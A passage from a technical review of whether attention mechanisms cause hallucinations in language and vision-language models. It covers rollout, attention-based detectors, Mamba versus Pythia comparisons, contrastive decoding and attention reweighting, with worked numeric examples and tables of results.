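with $R^{(0)}=I$. Suppose that in the first layer the word "lunch" gives 0.8 of its weight to an earlier "Thursday", and in the second layer the answer position gives 0.7 to "lunch" and nothing to "Thursday". The direct weight from the answer to "Thursday" is zero in both layers, but rollout gives $0.35\times0.4=0.14$. It still leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers, and averaging over heads discards the differences that Wang and colleagues found informative.

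Researchers were already disputing in 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text classifiers with an attention layer. They often found very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction, and the learned weights agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that choosing new weights separately for each example doesn't produce a model that anyone could have trained. They instead trained complete alternative models. When they reused the attention weights in a simpler classifier, the ordinary learned weights were often more useful than the alternatives. They also argued that the answer depends on whether an explanation must identify a prediction's actual cause or can be one of several plausible accounts.

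The formulas for a single head support both sides of the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Under full value collapse, the weights have no effect on the head's output, but they do affect the answer when the values differ and the head's output contributes to it. The claim that a model hallucinated because a head ignored "Thursday" is a claim about the actual cause, so it requires the stronger kind of explanation.

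Some detectors lose more information by summarizing each attention matrix with its singular values, numbers that describe how strongly the matrix can stretch vectors. A matrix has the same singular values as its transpose, in which rows and columns are swapped. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves that no measure built only on these values can recover the direction in which information flows. This result applies to LapEigvals, EigenTrack and part of LLM-Check.

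A small example shows what goes missing. Suppose three answer tokens each put all their attention on one prompt token. In a second pattern, one answer token divides its attention equally among three prompt tokens. Dahlem and colleagues normalize each weight by the square root of the total attention that the prompt token receives, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

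The two matrices are transposes of each other, and each has 1 as its only singular value. But the first could represent three tokens attending to an attention sink, while the second could represent one token combining three facts.

Dahlem and colleagues also checked whether such measures mainly detect text length. Controlling for length lowered AUROC by as much as 0.28. Some signal remained, but its direction depended on the dataset. Attention tended to be overly concentrated in hallucinated answers from HaluEval and overly diffuse in those from MedHallu, a medical benchmark.

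### What a detector's success implies about cause

A detector works if attention differs between hallucinated and correct answers for any reason. In the budget example, a head might fail to attend to "Thursday", so the model guesses. Or the model might favor "Tuesday" because of a pattern in its training data, so the copying heads find no match. Or the note might be long and badly written, which makes errors more likely and separately changes attention. A detector could score well in any of these cases, but only the first is a failure of attention to deliver the evidence.

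A signal in the prompt, before the answer begins, can't be a reaction to a wrong word that the model has already written, but it can still reflect the difficulty of the question. The signals that Hu and colleagues found before an invented object can also reflect that difficulty, and the model may have started leading up to the object several words earlier.

The labels are also a problem, because they mark whether an answer is right rather than whether it depends on the evidence. If a model ignores the document but gives the right answer from memory, the detector learns to treat that attention pattern as a sign of a good answer. It also learns to treat normal use of the evidence as a sign of hallucination when a model attends strongly to a sentence but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

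Labeling answers by whether they change when the relevant input is edited would be more informative. Researchers could give a model many pairs of notes that differ only in the day and sort the pairs by whether the answer changes. They could then compare attention to the day in the two groups, using notes of equal length and similar difficulty. If the heads that normally copy the day gave it less weight when the answer stayed the same, that would link low attention to insensitivity to the input rather than to errors in general. If the weights were the same in both groups, the detectors' success would need another explanation, such as the model's uncertainty or the effect of a word it had already generated.

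## What happens to hallucinations when attention is changed

If a model hallucinates because its attention heads give the evidence too little weight, then moving attention to the evidence should reduce hallucination and make the model's answers change when the evidence is edited to support a different answer. Moving attention away from the evidence should have the opposite effects. Some results already described fit this prediction, including the gains from scaling the softmax with input length and from restating a fact near the question, and the effect of switching off the heads that copy numbers from a prompt.

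However, the error rate can fall without the model becoming more sensitive to its input, especially when the questions have only two answers. Suppose a vision-language model is asked whether a picture contains a chair, and its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is −0.5 when there is a small chair and −3 when there is none. Adding 1 to both figures corrects the first answer and leaves the second one right. Accuracy rises because the model is more likely to answer "Yes", but the two figures are still 2.5 apart, so it is no better at telling the pictures apart.

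### Models without attention

The most drastic change is to remove attention. Mamba language models read tokens in order and update a fixed-size state, so they have no direct access to earlier tokens. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five Mamba models with five Pythia models of similar size, which use ordinary attention. Both families were trained on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

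The largest pair of models, at 2.8 billion parameters each, answered 200 hard factual questions without any supporting text. Each model got three right, and both gave a wrong fact on 182 questions. Removing attention therefore made no visible difference to recall errors, although a test on which nearly every answer is wrong can't detect a small difference.

The second test used 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia. For each one, Sadi and colleagues placed a false version ("Sydney") among unrelated true statements and asked the models about it. Two worked examples showed the models that they should answer only from the text. The table covers texts of 31 lines and leaves out the smallest pair of models, which often failed to read the false statement.

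| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood | Same, on facts both models knew | Unfamiliar true facts that Mamba read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 80 and 28 of 87 | 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 73 and 40 of 78 | 14 of 14 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 235 and 63 of 243 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 264 and 210 of 279 | 7 of 8 |

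The last two columns are controls. The Mamba models answered more of the questions correctly without the planted text, which might have made them harder to mislead, but the gap remains on facts that both models got right. They might also have seemed resistant because they failed to process the planted line, so Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that each model had got wrong without the text. Given these statements, the 790M and 2.8B models nearly always answered correctly. The other two failed on a quarter and a third of them and also show the widest gaps, so some of their apparent resistance may be a failure to process the text.

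Across the four pairs, the Mamba models repeated the falsehood in 47.3% of cases when it stood in the middle of the text, compared with 59.5% at the start and 63.7% at the end. The Pythia models repeated it in 94.1% to 98.2% of cases, wherever it stood. The effect of position on the Mamba models also suggests that they did not resist the falsehood only because they had memorized the correct fact, which would not explain why they resisted more in the middle. Memory clearly plays a part as well, since the Mamba models repeated only 35% of false statements about who wrote a book but 67% of those about capitals.

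The Pythia models, which Sadi and colleagues describe as deferring to misleading context, were following the instruction to answer from the text, which said Sydney. Answering Canberra ignores the input, just as answering Paris does when the document puts the Olympics on Mars. Removing attention therefore made models ignore their input more often, as the hypothesis predicts. This also means that attention carries a false statement into the answer as readily as a true one, so a model that uses its input well will repeat the errors in a faulty document.

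Mamba and Pythia differ in more than attention, and all these models are small and none was trained as an assistant. The comparison also doesn't show why a Pythia model sometimes fails to use a fact. Finding out requires changing how much influence the evidence has within a single model.

### Comparing answers with and without the passage

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model twice at each step, once with the supplied passage and once without it. If $z_c(y)$ and $z_0(y)$ are the scores of token $y$ in the two runs, the new score is

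$$z'(y)=z_c(y)+\alpha\,\bigl[z_c(y)-z_0(y)\bigr]$$

Suppose the model in the budget note example has only two candidate words. Without the note, "Thursday" scores 0 and "Tuesday" scores 4. With the note, "Thursday" rises to 3 and "Tuesday" stays at 4, so the model still gives "Thursday" a probability of only 0.27. With $\alpha=1$, the new scores are $3+3=6$ for "Thursday" and $4+0=4$ for "Tuesday", and the probability of "Thursday" rises to 0.88. Like the masked-word contrast used against overshadowing, the method can only amplify evidence that already affects the output scores.

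Editing the note doesn't affect the run without it, so for the same preceding words, any change the edit makes to $z_c$ becomes $1+\alpha$ times as large in the new score. The method therefore raises sensitivity to everything in the note, without changing the attention weights that produced the scores.

On NQ-Swap, which uses altered documents, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, from 9.6% to 37.7%. This is another sign that evidence often affects a model's output even when the model's answer contradicts it. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, gained much less, from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

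That side effect also appears in newer models. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict a memorized fact but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong.

An example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) suggests how context-aware decoding can produce a wrong answer when the passage agrees with what the model already believes. The question asks who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage gives the answer, Michael Gambon. Given the passage, the model answered Gambon with ordinary decoding but Richard Harris, the first actor, with context-aware decoding. For that to happen, the passage must have raised Harris's score by more than Gambon's.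 This is possible because a passage adds little to the score of a name the model was already sure of. For example, if Gambon scores 6 with and without the passage while Harris rises from 1 to 4, adding each name's increase to its score with the passage gives Gambon 6 and Harris 7.

For each token, Tao and Agrawal use the model's scores either with the passage or without it, and contrast the two only when neither run is decisive. That happened for 1% to 2% of tokens, and on a small sample, dropping the contrast hardly changed accuracy. Their count of harmful changes needs careful interpretation, though. One of their distracting passages states that it took until 1780 to ratify the Articles of Confederation and put the government into operation. The right answer is 1781, but the prompt asks for an answer from the references only, so a model that answers 1780 has arguably followed the instructions.

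Lee and colleagues also directly measured how sensitive the models were to the passage and to the instruction to use it. They replaced the passage with one from another question, and separately reversed the instruction. Replacing the passage changed the log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorized one 7.3 times as much as reversing the instruction did (the median over the six models). The instruction mattered mostly when the passage contradicted the memorized answer. When they amplified the two effects separately, with the instruction's effect amplified twice as strongly, they kept a 7.2-point gain on contradictory passages and gained 0.8 points on ordinary ones.

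### The same contrast with images

Visual contrastive decoding uses the same formula, but its second run sees a noisy copy of the image. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined its results on POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a picture. The object is present in exactly half the questions. If $A$ is the accuracy and $Y$ the share of "Yes" answers, the model says yes to a fraction $H$ of the objects that are there and a fraction $F$ of those that aren't, where

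$$H=A+Y-\tfrac12,\qquad F=Y-A+\tfrac12$$

The last two columns of the table come from applying this to their figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Adversarial" questions name objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Ordinary | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random objects | Contrastive | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
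| GQA, adversarial objects | Ordinary | 80.9% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | Contrastive | 78.0% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the first set, accuracy improved even though the model claimed to see absent objects almost four times as often. It had been missing many real objects, so pushing it towards answering "Yes" corrected more errors than it caused. On the second set, the same push made the results worse.

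The push towards "Yes" comes from the noisy run, in which the model said yes to only 28.2% of the images on the COCO questions. Subtracting that run's scores therefore favours "Yes" for nearly every picture. Noise also leaves much of the evidence intact. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe could still tell from the noisy run, much better than chance, whether the object was there. The subtraction cancels whatever evidence the two runs share. Removing a passage, by contrast, removes its evidence completely.

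They then measured how much the push raised "Yes" relative to "No". The average was 3.32 points when the model had wrongly said yes and 3.60 when it had correctly said yes. Adding the same constant for every question, without running the model a second time, reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for ordinary decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tried.

Image descriptions gave a similar result. With random sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA's descriptions named an object that wasn't in the image. Contrastive decoding barely changed this rate (57.2%), but replacing the contrastive term with random noise of similar size lowered it to 51.4%, and always choosing the most probable token lowered it to 50.0%. Much of the benefit that earlier papers reported came from a companion rule that discards improbable tokens, which makes sampling more like always choosing the most probable one.

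### More attention to the image

Other methods change the attention weights themselves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, switched off LLaVA-1.5's attention heads one at a time and picked the 20 whose removal most reduced the probability of hallucinated words. These heads gave text about 5.1 times as much total attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times in the heads that mattered least. When one of the 20 gives too much attention to text relative to the image, the method multiplies its attention to text by 0.1 and to the image by 3.5, which changes a ratio of 5.1 to 1 in favour of text into about 7 to 1 in favour of the image.

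This reallocation alone cut the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 51.8% to 32.1%, and a second step that evens out the attention weights cut it to 28.8%. The F1 score for named objects also rose from 0.83 to 0.86, so the model wasn't simply naming fewer objects. This is one of the better results for the hypothesis, but the main comparisons are with other decoding methods and partial versions of this one, not with the same change in 20 random heads. They also don't separate the effect of more attention to the image from that of less attention to the text, since every head gets both changes at once.

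More attention to the image helps with some questions more than others. Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, gradually amplified LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image. The model's F1 score on POPE rose steadily, by 3.11 points in total. Reefknot tests relations between objects, such as whether a man is blowing out the candles on a cake. The model's score on it improved only under mild amplification, then fell back to about where it began as amplification increased.

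Even the POPE gain is ambiguous, because F1, which equals $2H/(1+H+F)$ on POPE, can also rise when a model says yes more often. In the COCO rows above, contrastive decoding raises F1 from 85.5 to 88.2, a gain of almost the same size, while false sightings multiply.

The reverse experiment is more informative. Gong and colleagues had noticed that when the model described a relation wrongly, its attention tended to stay on the same parts of the image from word to word. They therefore mixed the previous step's attention into the current step's, and the relation score fell from 64.39 to 47.68 as the previous step's share rose to half. Mixing also changes how concentrated attention is. As a control, they reshaped the current attention to the same concentration without using the previous step, and the score fell to 55.86. About half the drop therefore came from holding attention where it had been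 and the rest from changing its concentration, so misplaced attention can cause relation errors, at least when it is misplaced deliberately.

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang et al., 2025) complicates the idea that sink tokens in the image are to blame. Its method, VisFlow, boosts attention to informative image tokens and also adjusts attention to sink tokens. It multiplies the sinks' attention by 0.4 for image descriptions but by 20 for POPE, where LLaVA's F1 on adversarial questions rises from 73.54 to 84.35. If attention to sinks took needed attention away from the rest of the image, multiplying it by 20 should have lowered the score.

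*Seeing Far and Clearly* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FarSight, a method meant to draw attention away from uninformative tokens. FarSight adds extra terms to the softmax denominator and then discards their weights. As with the learned constant tested on large document collections, the evidence gains no weight relative to other tokens within that head. FarSight still lowered the share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained hallucinations from 51.8% to 43.9% in Sun and colleagues' tests, so a better score after an attention change doesn't have to come from attention moving to the evidence.

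### Which part of the image

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, changed a model's attention to different parts of an image and recorded which way its answer moved. They started from heads that are good at locating objects and divided the image into high-attention and low-attention patches. Boosting the high-attention patches made the model more likely to say the object was present, while boosting the low-attention patches made it more likely to say the object was absent. Both effects appeared whether or not the object was there and whether or not the model's original answer was right.

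These boosts therefore change how readily the model says yes, but not how well it tells the two cases apart. The paper's examples help explain why. In one, the heads attended to a spoon in a person's hand, but the model said there was no spoon. In the other, the model mistook part of a toilet for a sink. More attention to the same patches would help the model recognize the spoon, but would also make it more likely to report the sink.

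One remedy uses the fact that high-attention image patches tend to cluster when the object is present and scatter when it isn't. The method finds the centre of these patches and increases attention to a square around it. If the object is present, the square mostly covers it. Otherwise, the square includes many low-attention patches, which push the answer towards "No".

The published accuracy and F1 scores let us calculate how often LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" when an object was present and when it was absent. Boosting the square raised recognition of random objects from 76% to 82%, while false positives stayed at 2%. For adversarial objects, recognition rose from 76% to 78% and false positives fell from 9.0% to 6.4%. A uniform push towards "Yes" can't explain that fall. The result for popular objects was less clear-cut, with recognition up from 76% to 83% and false positives up from 6.2% to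 7.9%. When the researchers boosted the high-attention patches directly instead of the square, accuracy on adversarial objects dropped below that of the unmodified model.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) builds a contrast into each head. The head computes two sets of attention weights, $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$, from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other:

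$$o=\sum_j\left(a^{(1)}_j-\lambda\,a^{(2)}_j\right)v_j$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ times the second set of attention weights from the first is meant to cancel attention that both sets give to irrelevant tokens, as a differential amplifier cancels noise common to its two inputs. Suppose the first set gives 0.60 to a sink, 0.10 to the evidence and 0.30 to the filler, and the second gives them 0.62, 0.02 and 0.36. With $\lambda=0.8$, the differences are 0.104, 0.084 and 0.012. The evidence, which had a third of the filler's weight in the first set, now has seven times the filler's weight.

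Subtraction slightly lowers the evidence's own weight, from 0.10 to 0.084, so the evidence gains only relative to everything else. The head responds a little less to a change from "Thursday" to "Monday" unless later steps scale its output up. Subtraction can also cancel the evidence's weight entirely. This would happen if the second set gave the evidence a weight of 0.125, and changing the value there would then have no direct effect.

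*Differential Transformer* reports less hallucination in summaries and question answering than with an ordinary transformer. Like gated attention, the design has to be trained into the model, so the comparison is between two separately trained models and doesn't show whether cancelling noise caused the reduction. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) had to train its own copy to study the mechanism because the original weights weren't public.

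*Beyond Logits* (2026) compares an existing vision-language model's attention maps for a clean and a noisy version of the same image. Across 500 captioned images, noise lowered attention at about 32% of positions, often because it hid something relevant. The method therefore subtracts the noisy map from the clean one only where noise increased attention. This at least avoids treating every effect of noise as a sign of hallucination, which was the problem with subtracting final scores.

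### How well the designs test for cause

The experiments differ a good deal in what they can rule out.

| Experiment | Main comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba and Pythia (Sadi and colleagues) | Matched models, with checks on reading and prior knowledge | Whether answers follow a planted statement |
| Separate contrasts (Lee and colleagues) | Same questions with altered and original passages | Change in the odds when the passage changes, and accuracy |
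| Image contrast (Bendre and colleagues) | A constant, random noise and greedy decoding | Push towards "Yes" for right and wrong answers |
| Rebalanced heads (Sun and colleagues) | Other decoding methods and partial versions | Benchmark scores |
| Attention held in place (Gong and colleagues) | Attention of equal concentration | Relation score |
| Boosted regions (Si and colleagues) | High- and low-attention patches, object present or absent | Direction of the answer, and accuracy |
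| VisFlow | Other decoding methods | Benchmark scores |

Only the first two track how an answer changes when the evidence in a text changes, and neither alters the attention weights of a trained model. The methods that alter those weights were mostly evaluated on benchmark scores. None of the main comparisons in the table uses random heads as a control, which is what made the experiment on number-copying heads convincing. A direct test would boost attention to "Thursday" in one copy of the note and to "Monday" in another, then check whether each answer matches its own copy. Boosting attention to a filler word by the same amount should not change the answer.

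In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced that fact with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. In a control, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong one reduced later errors about as much, and when asked the question on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The drop therefore does not show that the early mistake had kept the models from using what they knew.
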